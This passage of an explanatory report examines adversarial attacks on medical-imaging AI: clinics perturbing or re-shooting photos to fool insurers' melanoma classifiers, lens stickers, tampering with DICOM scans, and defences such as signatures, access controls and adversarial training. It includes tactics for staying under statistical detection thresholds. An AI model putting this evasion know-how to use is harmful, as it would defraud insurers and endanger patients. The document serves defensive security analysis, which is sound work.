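If an insurer requires a positive result from a melanoma classifier before it pays for a mole's removal, a dishonest clinic could alter the image to get paid. It already has the access it needs because it controls the camera, the patient's position and the file.

Submitting a photograph of another patient's melanoma is the easiest trick, but it is harder to repeat. Finlayson and colleagues note that skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images can be as distinctive as fingerprints. Software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search past claims for the same skin. A perturbation passes both checks because it leaves the patient's identifying features intact.

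To compute an adversarial perturbation, the clinic needs a copy of the classifier or a good surrogate. Without either, it could search by trial and error, but each trial would be a claim in the insurer's records. Vassilev and colleagues give a figure of fewer than 1,000 queries per attack, but even 500 claims for the same mole would stand out. If the insurer lets clinics check their images before submitting a claim, the search becomes much easier to hide.

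The clinic also has to avoid standing out, which limits how much it can gain. Suppose it sends 400 pictures a year, and similar clinics get approval for 20% of theirs. It should get about 80 approvals, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8. If perturbations raise the number to 120, the clinic is five standard deviations above the average, and the insurer can see that something is wrong without examining the pictures. If the clinic perturbs ten borderline pictures, it earns only ten extra fees, but its 90 approvals are within ordinary variation, and a specialist who reviewed any of the ten might well agree with the removal.

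Existing methods of fraud have worked on a much larger scale. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, apparently without fooling any image classifier. They present him as the kind of person who would use a perturbation if an insurer's software blocked his claims, but his case equally shows that he had no reason to use one without such software.

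### A patient who wants a reassuring result

A patient who uses a phone app to check a worrying mole has complete control over the picture, and no doctor sees it. He can keep taking pictures until the app gives the answer he wants, so he doesn't need to put ink beside the mole or a sticker on the lens.

Even if an app recognizes a patient's melanoma in 80% of photographs, three independent attempts give him a 49% chance of at least one "benign" result. A dishonest dermatologist could make the same selection by choosing the angle, but here the patient deceives himself and may not realize it.

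A user has reason to deceive a mole-checking app only if someone else relies on its result, such as an insurer that accepts it instead of an examination. Even then, photographing a different mole is easier than designing a sticker to fool the app.

The sticker is a more serious threat when the patient doesn't know about it. For example, a sticker on a tablet that a pharmacy uses for skin checks could affect every customer, and the person who put it there would need only a moment alone with the device.

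### An intruder who wants to harm one person

Getting into a hospital may not be the hardest part of altering a clinical image. *Hospital security compromised by social engineering and poor network practices* (SC Media, 2026) describes how the security tester Dahvid Schloss posed as a new employee and talked his way past a nurse into a restricted records room. He also found that MRI machines were often on the same network as the guest Wi-Fi, and that patient data crossed it unencrypted. This is one tester's account, and being able to read network traffic does not mean an attacker could change a scan unnoticed.

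The intruder also needs the victim to have a scan at that hospital, and has to find and change it before a radiologist reads it. That might leave days for a routine scan but only minutes for an emergency one.

An adversarial perturbation would probably only delay the radiologist's reading of a scan, by making the software miss a bleed and leave the scan lower on the reading list. The delay could be dangerous in an emergency, but that is also when the intruder has the least time to act. To make the radiologist give a wrong diagnosis, the intruder would need to use content tampering.

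An intruder can erase a cancer from a scan only if the victim has one. Adding a fake cancer could cause distress and an unnecessary biopsy, but later tests would probably show that it was fake.

Editing the written report would take less skill and could be enough, because the doctor who ordered the scan often acts on the report without studying the images. But another radiologist reviewing the case could catch a false report by comparing it with the genuine scan, which would be harder if the scan had been convincingly altered to support the wrong diagnosis.

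### Why not choose a simpler crime?

Somebody who can write to the image archive can often do more harm with less effort than by altering an image. Changing a sentence in a report takes no machine learning. Swapping the names on two scans gives each patient a genuine image of somebody else's body, so software that looks for manipulated pixels would find nothing. Encrypting the servers stops the whole hospital, and criminals can demand money to restore them.

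Two well-known attacks show how much damage encryption does. *When your AI reads the ransom note*, AuntMinnieEurope's report from the 2026 European radiology congress, describes how an employee of Ireland's health service clicked on an email in March 2021. Eight weeks later, ransomware hit all 54 of the country's acute hospitals. During the week it took for the decryption key to arrive, radiologists wrote reports by hand and hospitals sent junior doctors out to buy hard drives. The 2024 attack on Synnovis, a pathology provider, cost the NHS about £30 million, according to the University of East Anglia's *How chaos theory could turn every NHS scan into its own fortress*.

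People who attack hospitals mostly want money. John Riggi, cybersecurity adviser to the American Hospital Association, attributes the vast majority of ransomware attacks on US healthcare to foreign gangs hoping for a large payout (full quote in AHA, 2026). Such gangs have little to gain from making a classifier miss a collapsed lung.

The objection is largely right about outside intruders, but it is weaker for people who supply the image legitimately. The dishonest clinic can't edit the insurer's decision, because the insurer's software makes it on the insurer's own computers. The clinic controls only what it sends. If no person looks at the image, a change that fools only the software is enough.

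Physical attacks avoid the objection in another way, since they need no write access. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who fixes an adversarial patch to the lens of a retinal camera so that another company's software finds disease in every patient. The ophthalmologist could instead submit a diseased patient's image, so the patch offers an advantage only if someone checks whose eye is in the image.

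Some attackers may also choose a perturbation because they can deny it. A wrong answer on a borderline image looks like one of the software's usual mistakes, whereas a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, and a false report contradicts the scan. But staying deniable limits how often an attacker can act, as the clinic's approval figures show, and deniability is lost if somebody finds the sticker or compares the file with an untouched original.

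Scale is a weaker reason for an attacker to alter images. One lens sticker affects every picture the camera takes, and one universal perturbation can affect every scan that passes through a server, but ransomware shut down the systems of 54 hospitals at once.

Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, expects future extortionists to tell a hospital that they have corrupted a small percentage of its data and to sell it a list of the files it can trust. If 1,000 scans in an archive of a million were false, a hospital that checked 100 at random would have about a 90% chance of picking none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰). Even if it picked one, the radiologist might not recognize the change. The hospital could compare its files with a backup from before the break-in, so the criminals would have to corrupt the backups too, or have been in the system for a long time. They might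 also alter only a handful of scans as proof and lie about the rest, which would be much less work.

### What has been recorded

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in healthcare. As of December 2026, there still seems to be no publicly confirmed case of somebody using an adversarial perturbation or a fabricated scan to change a real patient's diagnosis.

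*Incident Report*, published on the website AI Security Wire, describes an attack on an NHS trust in the east of England, supposedly confirmed in May 2026. According to the page, an intruder added one universal perturbation to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays over six weeks so that the screening software would miss disease. The page names neither the trust nor the software supplier, and no trust, regulator or newspaper appears to have confirmed the story.

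The account's technical details are also hard to reconcile. It describes the perturbation as producing confident negative answers, which would push the software's scores towards zero. Yet the supplier supposedly noticed the attack because scores that normally sat near zero or one had moved to the middle of the range. A poorly working perturbation might cause that, but the page does not suggest that it worked poorly. Without confirmation from the trust or a regulator, the story is not evidence that such an attack has happened.

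Incident databases can also mislead. The OECD's AI incident monitor entry *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026) lists misdiagnosis and fraudulent litigation among the dangers, but it covers the experiment in which Tordjman and colleagues showed synthetic X-rays to radiologists, not an attack on a hospital.

Ordinary cybercrime, by contrast, fills the records. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives these figures for US healthcare in 2025, and AHA (2025) gives those for 2024:

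| Complaints from US healthcare | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 238 | 460 |
| Data breaches | 206 | 182 |
| Total | 444 | 642 |

Ransomware complaints nearly doubled in a year, while complaints about data breaches fell by 12%. Part of the increase could come from more victims reporting, since these are complaints rather than confirmed attacks. The count also excludes victims who reported directly to an FBI field office.

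The FBI's list of crime types has no category for altered medical records or images. A hospital that discovered a falsified scan would have to report it as a data breach, malware or "other", so the FBI's figures would not show it separately. Keen quotes Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of an imaging informatics society, as saying that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. Chen also says that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, but this is hard to establish without data.

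Insiders cause many incidents that never reach a crime report. International Business Times UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed* (2026) reports that NHS trusts have investigated 2,914 patient data breaches since 2021 and referred 409 (14%) to the privacy regulator. Most such breaches involve somebody seeing or disclosing a record, not changing it. Monitoring varied between trusts, so a low count at one could mean either that its staff behaved well or that nobody checked.

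The comparison with ransomware is therefore uneven, because a victim of ransomware always knows about it. Suppose there had been 100 successful attacks on clinical images. If investigators had a 10% chance of recognizing each one as deliberate, they would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of missing all 100, so the lack of confirmed cases would be strong evidence that there were fewer. With a 1% chance of recognizing each attack, they would miss all of them 37% of the time.

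The chance of detection surely depends on the method. If somebody kept adding tumours to scans, surgeons and pathologists would keep finding healthy tissue, and the hospital would probably investigate, though it might first suspect a faulty scanner or a patient mix-up. If a perturbation makes software miss a finding, the miss looks like an ordinary software error unless somebody has kept the original file. If a clinic submits whichever photograph gets the best score, there is no altered file to find.

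## Hospital access controls and proof that an image is unchanged

Computer security can make it much harder to alter a scan between the scanner and the radiologist, but thousands of imaging systems lack even basic protection. Security can't prevent a clinic from submitting whichever photograph scores best.

### Imaging systems open to the internet

DICOM was designed when hospital networks were cut off from the internet, and it still does little to check who is connecting. To exchange images with a server, a program first requests an "association", giving its own name and the server's. These names, called AE titles, are sent unencrypted and anyone can enter another program's, so they help to route images but do not prove who is connecting. The standard has an optional field for a password or stronger credentials, which the server may ignore. Once a server accepts the association, most software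 lets the connecting program search for patients, download their images and store new ones without any further check.

In January 2026, Yaben, Elzer and colleagues searched the internet for DICOM servers (*Is That Really My X-Ray?*, 2026). They requested an association with each one without giving credentials, then sent an echo command, which only tests the connection. At first, 6,646 addresses seemed to run DICOM. The researchers discarded 2,625 as probable decoys or other false positives, for example because an address answered on more than three of the five ports they tried. Of the remaining 4,021, only 42 refused the association. The other 3,979 accepted both the association and the echo command, and none of them used encryption.

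Yaben and colleagues did not try to read or store patient images, so they don't know how many of the servers would have allowed it. But they also installed six imaging products, and every one let any program that completed the association use the full set of commands. They could link only five addresses to hospitals and several more to clinics. Most of the other owners are unknown, and some may be vets or laboratories. An earlier scan that they cite did examine the contents of servers, and found more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 of them.

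Other counts are similar. *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a report by Huq and Alves from the security company TrendAI, found 3,627 exposed servers in late 2025. Only five used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM, and 321 ran a 2009 version of an image viewer. Almost a third were in commercial clouds, where the customer has to set up the security features the provider offers.

The number of exposed servers seems to have grown. AuntMinnie's *Unprotected image servers remain a global problem* reports 719 servers fully open to outside DICOM connections in 2014 and 804 in 2016, about a fifth of the latest figure. Some of the increase may come from differences in method, since results depend on which ports researchers scan. For the UK, Huq and Alves counted 75 servers, while Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports just over 30 on port 104 alone. None of these scans can show what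 share of all imaging servers is open, because servers behind a firewall don't respond.

It is also unclear how many people exploit the openings. Yaben and colleagues ran two decoy servers for 324 days, and most visitors who sent an echo command did not go on to take data. The team suspects that skilled attackers recognized the decoys, but researchers who scan the internet also send this command and stop there, as the team did.

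### Discs, cameras and suppliers

An archive with no internet address still receives files from outside, because patients bring scans from other hospitals on discs. The first 128 bytes of a DICOM file on a disc may contain anything, and in 2019 a researcher showed that a file could be both a valid scan and a working Windows program. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, explain that the DICOM network protocol drops these bytes when it sends an image, but software that imports images from discs has to blank them itself.

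Endoscopes and clinical cameras have added more entry points. According to *10 Steps to Strategically Build and Implement your Enterprise Imaging System*, departments used to keep images from these devices on a local computer or on paper, but now send them straight into the hospital network.

Suppliers often connect remotely to maintain their equipment, so an intruder who breaks into a supplier may reach its customers too. Keen reports that the radiologist Benoît Desjardins recommends contracts requiring suppliers to list the software components in their devices, report breaches and hand over their logs on request.

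### What each access control stops

Network segmentation divides a hospital's network into parts and blocks most traffic between them. A CT scanner may need to exchange data only with the worklist, the archive and a maintenance server. If the network allows only those connections, a visitor on the guest Wi-Fi can't reach the scanner. But segmentation would not have stopped Mirsky and colleagues, who put their device between the scanner and the archive.

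TLS, the protocol that secures websites, does protect that connection, and DICOM has supported it since 2000. Each machine holds a private key and a certificate, a file that links the matching public key to the machine's name. In a mutually authenticated connection, each machine checks the other's certificate and verifies that the other holds the private key. They then encrypt the images and add a check value to each message, so a device on the cable cannot read a scan or change it unnoticed. If only the archive has to show a certificate, as on most websites, an impostor can still pose as a scanner and send false images.

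An old scanner that doesn't support TLS can send its images through a gateway that does, though the cable between the two stays unprotected. Staff also have to check that the encryption works. It did not work in the hospital where Mirsky and colleagues ran their test.

TLS protects images only while they are being sent. Inside the archive, the hospital relies on user accounts to protect them. Each person should have their own account, with only the rights their job requires ("least privilege"). A radiologist needs to read scans and write reports but not overwrite pixels, and AI software needs to add results but not replace originals. Such controls are fairly new to imaging. Eichelberg and colleagues note that until 2004, a workstation could not use DICOM to identify to the archive which user was requesting an image.

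Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. It does not stop an employee who misuses their own account, and it does not suit connections between machines, which need certificates instead.

Audit logs record who opened, changed or sent each file. They rarely prevent tampering, but they can discourage employees from trying it and help investigators find other scans that the same person altered. The logs should go to a separate server where the archive's administrators can't edit them, because an intruder will want to erase the evidence.

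Backups let a hospital recover from encryption or tampering if the intruder can't reach them too. Recovery teams work backwards through the copies to find when an attack began, according to James Whitfill, an executive at an Arizona hospital group quoted by Keen. He says the investigation alone may take at least a week. Scanners keep working during this time, but most delete images automatically once their storage is full, so he recommends adding storage in advance.

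### More flaws and slow repairs

Hospitals also need to install security updates, but Yaben and colleagues found that many of the exposed servers don't get them. Of the 3,979 servers, 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. About 700 ran versions of DCMTK, a free DICOM toolkit built into many products, with a serious flaw that had been public since 2022. The researchers scanned again in April, warned the owners they could identify, and scanned a third time in May. Fewer than 5% of the changes between the last two scans were real improvements. Yaben and colleagues estimate that up to half of the exposed services receive no maintenance.

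The number of known security flaws is growing fast. In November 2026, Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Suppose researchers find eight flaws a year in a scanner's software and the manufacturer releases an update every six months. Each flaw then stays open for three months on average, so about two are open at any time (8 × 0.25). If researchers find 16 a year, about four are open, and the manufacturer would have to release updates twice as often to get back to two.

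Hospital scanners may be attacked even though attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. A hospital can't always install updates on its own schedule, because the manufacturer may first have to test how they affect a certified medical device. For machines that no longer get updates, network segmentation is the most practical protection. 24x7's *AdvaMed Releases Whitepaper Medical Imaging Cybersecurity* reports that device makers warn of a higher risk of unresolved infections on outdated scanners.

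### From a hash to a signature

Access controls make it harder to change an image, but they don't show whether somebody has changed it. To check for changes, software can compute a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the data. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. If a single pixel changes by one level, about half of those bits change.

A hash detects a faint perturbation as reliably as an erased tumour. An ordinary checksum would be much weaker. If it were just the sum of all pixel values, an attacker could keep it unchanged by raising one pixel and lowering another by the same amount.

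A hospital can use hashes without new equipment. A list of hashes for a million files takes up 32 megabytes, so it fits on a memory stick that can be kept in a safe. If an extortionist claimed to have altered a few hundred scans, the hospital could recompute every hash and compare it with the list, instead of checking only a sample.

The list doesn't help another machine that has just received a scan and has no trustworthy copy of its hash. Sending the hash along with the file is not enough, because whoever alters the scan can compute a new hash. A digital signature solves this problem:

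1. The scanner computes the hash h of the pixels and selected header fields.
2. It uses its private key to turn h into a signature s.
3. It stores s in the file, together with its certificate.
4. The receiving software checks that it trusts the certificate, and recomputes the hash from the file it has received.
5. It uses the public key in the certificate to recover the original hash from s, and compares the two.

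DICOM signatures can use RSA, which turns a scan's hash h into a signature s = hᵈ mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The receiver recovers the hash as h = sᵉ mod n and compares it with the hash of the scan received. The numbers n and e form the public key, and d is private. For example, if n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 4 has the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and the receiver recovers 16³ mod 33 = 4. If somebody alters the scan and its hash becomes 9, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. The attacker would need to replace 16 with 15, the correct signature for 9, and computing that requires d. With numbers this small, anyone can work out d from the factors of 33. Real keys use values of n hundreds of digits long, which are impractical to factor.

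### What the signature covers and who checks it

NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the security part of the DICOM standard, includes a profile for signatures made by the device that creates an image. It describes the profile as a "lifetime data integrity check" on the pixels. The signature must cover at least the pixels, equipment details, and the identification numbers of the image, series and study.

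The patient's name and ID are not on that minimum list. If a scanner signs only what the profile requires, somebody could swap the names on two scans and both signatures would still be valid. Manufacturers may sign more fields, and signing the name and ID would make such a swap detectable. But correcting a misspelled name would then invalidate the signature, so the hospital would need a way to sign corrections.

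A technologist or doctor can add a separate signature, which would record who approved the image. The imaging software identifies the signer through a login or smart card, according to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026).

Software should check an image's signature just before it uses the image. In the fatty-liver system that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, the archive sends a copy of each scan to a cloud server and the radiologist reads the original. If only the archive checked signatures, it would not detect a change to the cloud copy, so the AI software and the radiologist's workstation both need to check. Somebody who controls the cloud server could still alter the image after the check, or alter the model.

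The AI software should also sign its results. Changing the liver measurement before it reaches the report would be easier than computing a perturbation, and the radiologist's scan would look untouched. The DICOM profile already covers structured reports and the outlines that software draws around organs.

### Reprocessing, missing signatures and keys

Adjusting the contrast on a screen doesn't change the stored file, so its digital signature remains valid. Lossy compression invalidates the signature, as does replacing the identification numbers to hide the patient's identity from an outside supplier. A reconstruction with thinner slices is a new set of images, so the scanner's signature on the old set doesn't cover it. In all three cases, the software should check the original signature, make the change and sign the result with its own key.

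Archives face a similar problem even when they only pass images on, because they may store a number in a different format or trim empty space from a text field. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2022a* (2022) requires systems that follow its secure-use profile to check signatures on arrival wherever possible. Before sending an image on, these systems must remove any signature that such harmless changes may have invalidated and sign the fields they were able to verify.

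The workstation then relies on the archive's signature instead of the scanner's, so an intruder who controls the archive could alter a scan and have the archive sign it. The hospital could guard against this by keeping the original file, with the scanner's signature, in storage that the archive can't overwrite.

An attacker can also delete a signature. Eichelberg and colleagues point out that this works wherever signed and unsigned images are both in use, because a missing signature is not unusual there. The hospital would need a list of the scanners that sign, and would have to treat any unsigned image from them as suspect. In an emergency, the radiologist could read the scan on the scanner's own screen while somebody investigates.

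Anyone who copies a scanner's private key can sign forged images, so the hospital has to protect the keys, replace them regularly and revoke the certificate for any stolen key. DICOM leaves it to each site to issue and distribute certificates. In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues found no widely accepted standard for renewing certificates automatically in a PACS.

Hospitals keep scans for longer than the few years a certificate typically lasts. An outside timestamping service can confirm that a signature already existed on a certain date, before the key expired or somebody stole it. Publishing the hash in a blockchain does the same without relying on a single service, but neither method shows that the image was genuine when the scanner signed it.

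NEMA's 2026 edition still permits the MD5 hash function, although it notes that MD5's inventors advise against using it. People can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a hospital should require SHA-256 or a longer version.

### How many hospitals sign their images

DICOM has included digital signatures since 2001. Nobody seems to have published a count of the hospitals that use them, but the available evidence suggests very few do. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* attributed the slow uptake to the lack of a widely used system for issuing and checking certificates. Eichelberg and colleagues wrote in 2020 that very few scanners could sign images. Hospitals had little reason to ask for the feature while most of their other equipment lacked it, which gave manufacturers little incentive to add it.

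OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* documents code for the creator's signature in DCMTK, the toolkit that Yaben and colleagues found on 1,477 exposed systems, so the software is not the obstacle to signing images.

A hospital could also put a small computer beside each scanner to sign images as they leave, a solution that Eichelberg and colleagues mention for scanners that can't sign their own images. The computer has to be right next to the scanner because if an intruder put a device like the one Mirsky and colleagues used between the two, the computer would sign the altered scans.

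### Changes made before the signature

A valid signature shows only that the data have not changed since somebody with the key signed them. If there is ink beside a mole or a sticker on the lens, the camera records the ink, or the smudge the sticker causes, and signs the photograph. The signature is valid, but the classifier still gives the wrong answer. The signature would also be valid if somebody photographed another person's mole, chose a misleading angle or pointed the camera at a synthetic image on a monitor. Malware inside a scanner could alter the slices before the scanner signs them.

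Physical custody of the cameras protects better against stickers. A clinic can lock its cameras away, record who takes them out and inspect the lenses. It can also photograph a plain white card every morning, and software could compare each picture with a reference. In the earlier example, a dot on the lens darkened an area from 200 to 155, which is easy to overlook on skin but obvious on a white card.

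Access controls and proof that an image is unchanged don't help when patients take the images with their own phones, or when the clinic is the attacker. Ink on the skin is also hard to rule out, since surgeons have good reasons to draw there. The remaining defences in these cases are a model that resists such marks and software that detects unusual images.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark hides information in an image's pixels as a faint pattern that software can find but people can hardly see. A "fragile" watermark breaks when anyone edits the image, which reveals tampering, while a "robust" one survives compression and identifies the source. According to Eichelberg and colleagues, the main advantage of watermarks over signatures is that they are harder to remove.

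Watermarks have serious drawbacks in medicine, however. They alter the image, so most designs leave the region a doctor needs to examine unmarked, and software can't always identify that region. Checking a watermark usually requires a secret key, which the hospital has to share safely. There is no common standard, so one supplier's software may not recognize another's watermark.

Watermarks could also affect AI. A watermark is a small change to many pixels, much like an adversarial perturbation, but it isn't designed to cause a wrong answer. Random changes of that size hardly affected the classifiers that Bortsova and colleagues tested. Eichelberg and colleagues are more concerned about training. If one hospital watermarks its scans and also treats most of the cancer patients, a model could learn to associate the watermark with cancer.

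A provenance record describes an image's history, including which device made it, how software changed it and who approved the result. The C2PA standard, developed for news and consumer photographs, attaches a signed provenance record to the file. It would suit reprocessed scans well because it could list each step instead of replacing one signature with another. But the record is only as reliable as the devices that write it, and removing it leaves an ordinary image with no recorded history.

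### Professional guidance

In August 2025, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the imaging informatics society SIIM endorsed a white paper, *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025), which replaces guidance from 2019. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it recommends physical access controls, encryption, backups, firewalls, regular updates, disabling unused ports and allowing only approved programs to run. It also recommends that hospitals set up response teams and practise responding to an attack.

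Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* reports that the paper it summarises treats staff training as central, because most successful attacks exploit human behaviour. For cloud and AI services, the paper suggests encrypting data, checking that suppliers comply and monitoring for adversarial threats. Hardner (2026), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk*, reports its warning that an outside service can become a single point of failure.

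*Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)*, a guide that Cawthra, Kuruvilla and colleagues (2020) wrote for NIST, provides an example design for hospitals. It combines commercially available products into a network with separate zones, authentication and access control. HIPAA Journal reports that the final version added remote storage. Protecting the archive also matters because an intruder could use it to reach other hospital systems, according to the guide.

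### Legal duties in the US and the EU

In the United States, the Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to protect electronic patient data, including from improper alteration. The government proposed a much stricter version in January 2025. Its requirements include encryption, multi-factor login, network segmentation and annual penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

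That version is still a proposal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the health department moved the target date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it as a long-term action. The existing Security Rule remains fully enforceable, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. The final rule that the department published on 19 November 2026 changes HIPAA's Privacy Rule instead. Those changes mainly concern patients' access to their records and information sharing between providers, according to Hellman's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026).

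Some of the proposed rule's wording is also vague. The rule would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" but doesn't name any. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) criticizes this omission.

In the EU, the NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and larger healthcare providers to manage security risks through measures that include backups, access control, supplier checks and, where appropriate, encryption and multi-factor login. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, followed by a final report within a month. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many missed the deadline. Keen reports at least 289 cybersecurity incidents at EU healthcare providers in 2024, more than in any other essential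 sector.

Neither law specifically requires hospitals to sign images. Device makers have separate security duties, but a scanner that can sign images offers no protection if the hospital never turns the feature on.

### Controls and attack points

The table shows what each control does at the places where somebody could alter an image. A dash means little or no effect.

| Control | Skin, lens or camera | Hospital network | Archive | AI server | What still gets past it |
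|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody and daily checks of cameras | Reveals stickers | – | – | – | Ink, or a chosen angle |
| Network segmentation | – | Keeps other devices out | Keeps other devices out | Helps if the server is in the hospital | A device placed inside the segment |
| Individual accounts with least privilege | – | – | Limits what each user can change | Limits what each user can change | Staff who misuse rights they need |
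| Multi-factor login | – | – | Blocks stolen passwords | Blocks stolen passwords | Insiders, and links between machines |
| TLS with certificates on both sides | – | Prevents unnoticed changes | Rejects unknown machines | Rejects unknown machines | Changes before or after the transfer |
| Separate audit logs | – | – | Help trace changes | Help trace changes | Anything the system doesn't record |
| Offline backups and hash lists | – | – | Identify and restore altered files | – | Files altered before the first copy |
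| Scanner signature, checked just before use | – | Reveals changes | Reveals changes | Reveals changes made before the check | Changes before signing, and stolen keys |
| Watermark | – | May reveal changes | May reveal changes | May reveal changes | Edits to areas it doesn't cover |

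## Making the model harder to fool and detecting altered inputs

Where hospital security cannot help, a developer can train the model to resist small changes or add software that flags suspicious images. Both approaches cause mistakes on ordinary images, which vastly outnumber altered ones.

### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to minimize the loss on clean images. Adversarial training minimizes the loss under the worst perturbation that the attacker may use:

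min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the model, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel changes by more than ε. For each batch of training images, the program searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, usually with a few steps of PGD. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Each adjustment changes the model, so the program has to compute new perturbations for every batch.

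For a linear classifier with two classes, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can cut the correct class's lead by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose a tumour's outline gives the correct class a lead of 100 points through weights whose absolute values sum to 5, and a faint texture adds 20 points through weights whose absolute values sum to 50. If the attacker can change every pixel by two levels, the lead can drop from 120 points on a clean image to 120 − 2 × 55 = 10. Without the texture, it would drop only to 100 − 2 × 5 = 90. Adversarial training therefore teaches the classifier to ignore the texture, even though the texture helps on clean images.

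Medical models use faint patterns of this kind, as Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They perturbed each training image towards a randomly chosen class and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the images would look unchanged but mislabelled. A new model trained only on these images still averaged 59% accuracy across the nine classes on ordinary pictures of bowel tissue, compared with 11% for guessing. It can only have learned from the patterns that the perturbations had changed.

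### The cost in clean accuracy

Mouton and colleagues then trained models adversarially on five kinds of medical image, with ε at 4/255. Their loss adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduced the ordinary models' accuracy to almost zero, while the adversarially trained ones kept 57% to 74%. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points, including from 88.6% to 76.1% on bowel tissue and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the models had no pretraining, so the drop for a commercial product could be quite different.

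It also depends on the network. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) trained five network designs on dermatoscope images and tested them on 660 other images. They used an ε of 2/255 in training and 4/255 in the tests. The last two columns show how the adversarially trained networks performed under attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | One-step attack | Strongest attack |
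|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6% | 70.2% | 85.6% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 88.9% | 60.2% | 82.7% | 27.9% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 46.5% | 80.8% | 7.4% |

Three of these networks did better under the one-step attack than on clean images, which should not happen, since an attacker could always leave the image unchanged. This is possibly because the perturbation depends on the correct label, so a network can learn to infer the label from it. EfficientNet-B2 is also less accurate on clean images than it would be if it called every lesion benign, which suggests its training failed. Neethunath and colleagues trained each network only once. ConvNeXt's results are plausible, but the table is weak evidence for a general ranking of designs.

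Papers on robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 184 published models that classify everyday photographs. On average, the robust models were 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark, and the gap was 8.5 points for the 30 models that sort photographs into a thousand classes. Only two models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by 0.4 points. About half of the comparisons used a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

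Making a model more robust may not always reduce its accuracy. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports that adversarial training made a model much more robust while preserving its performance. But that model judges the quality of CT images by locating faint objects in them, which is a narrower task than diagnosis.

Adversarial training can also help with poor images. When Mouton and colleagues tested their models on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images, the adversarially trained models did better on four of the five tasks. On the retinal scans, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. A clinic that receives many poor images might accept some loss of accuracy on good ones for that reason alone, although including blurred and noisy images in ordinary training might work about as well.

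### Changes larger than the training allowed

The formula covers only perturbations within the limit, which is four levels per pixel when ε is 4/255. The lens dot in the earlier example darkened the picture by 45 levels at its centre, and a camera that makes red 10% stronger raises a red value of 200 by 20 levels. Training on small changes may still help with larger ones, as the results on degraded images suggest, but the method doesn't guarantee it. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model can overfit to the type of attack used in training.

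A developer could replace the inner search with one over lens dots or colour shifts. The model would then resist those perturbations, and the attacker would look for a different kind.

Images altered by a diffusion model are even harder to defend against, because no simple limit describes the changes. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* tested several defences on a classifier whose AUC the attack had lowered from 0.80 to 0.44. Smoothing and JPEG compression each raised the AUC to 0.46. Retraining with 75% adversarial examples raised it to 0.54, barely better than guessing. Full recovery may have been impossible, because the retraining kept the original labels even though the edits may have changed the disease that some X-rays showed.

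### A guarantee against one patch

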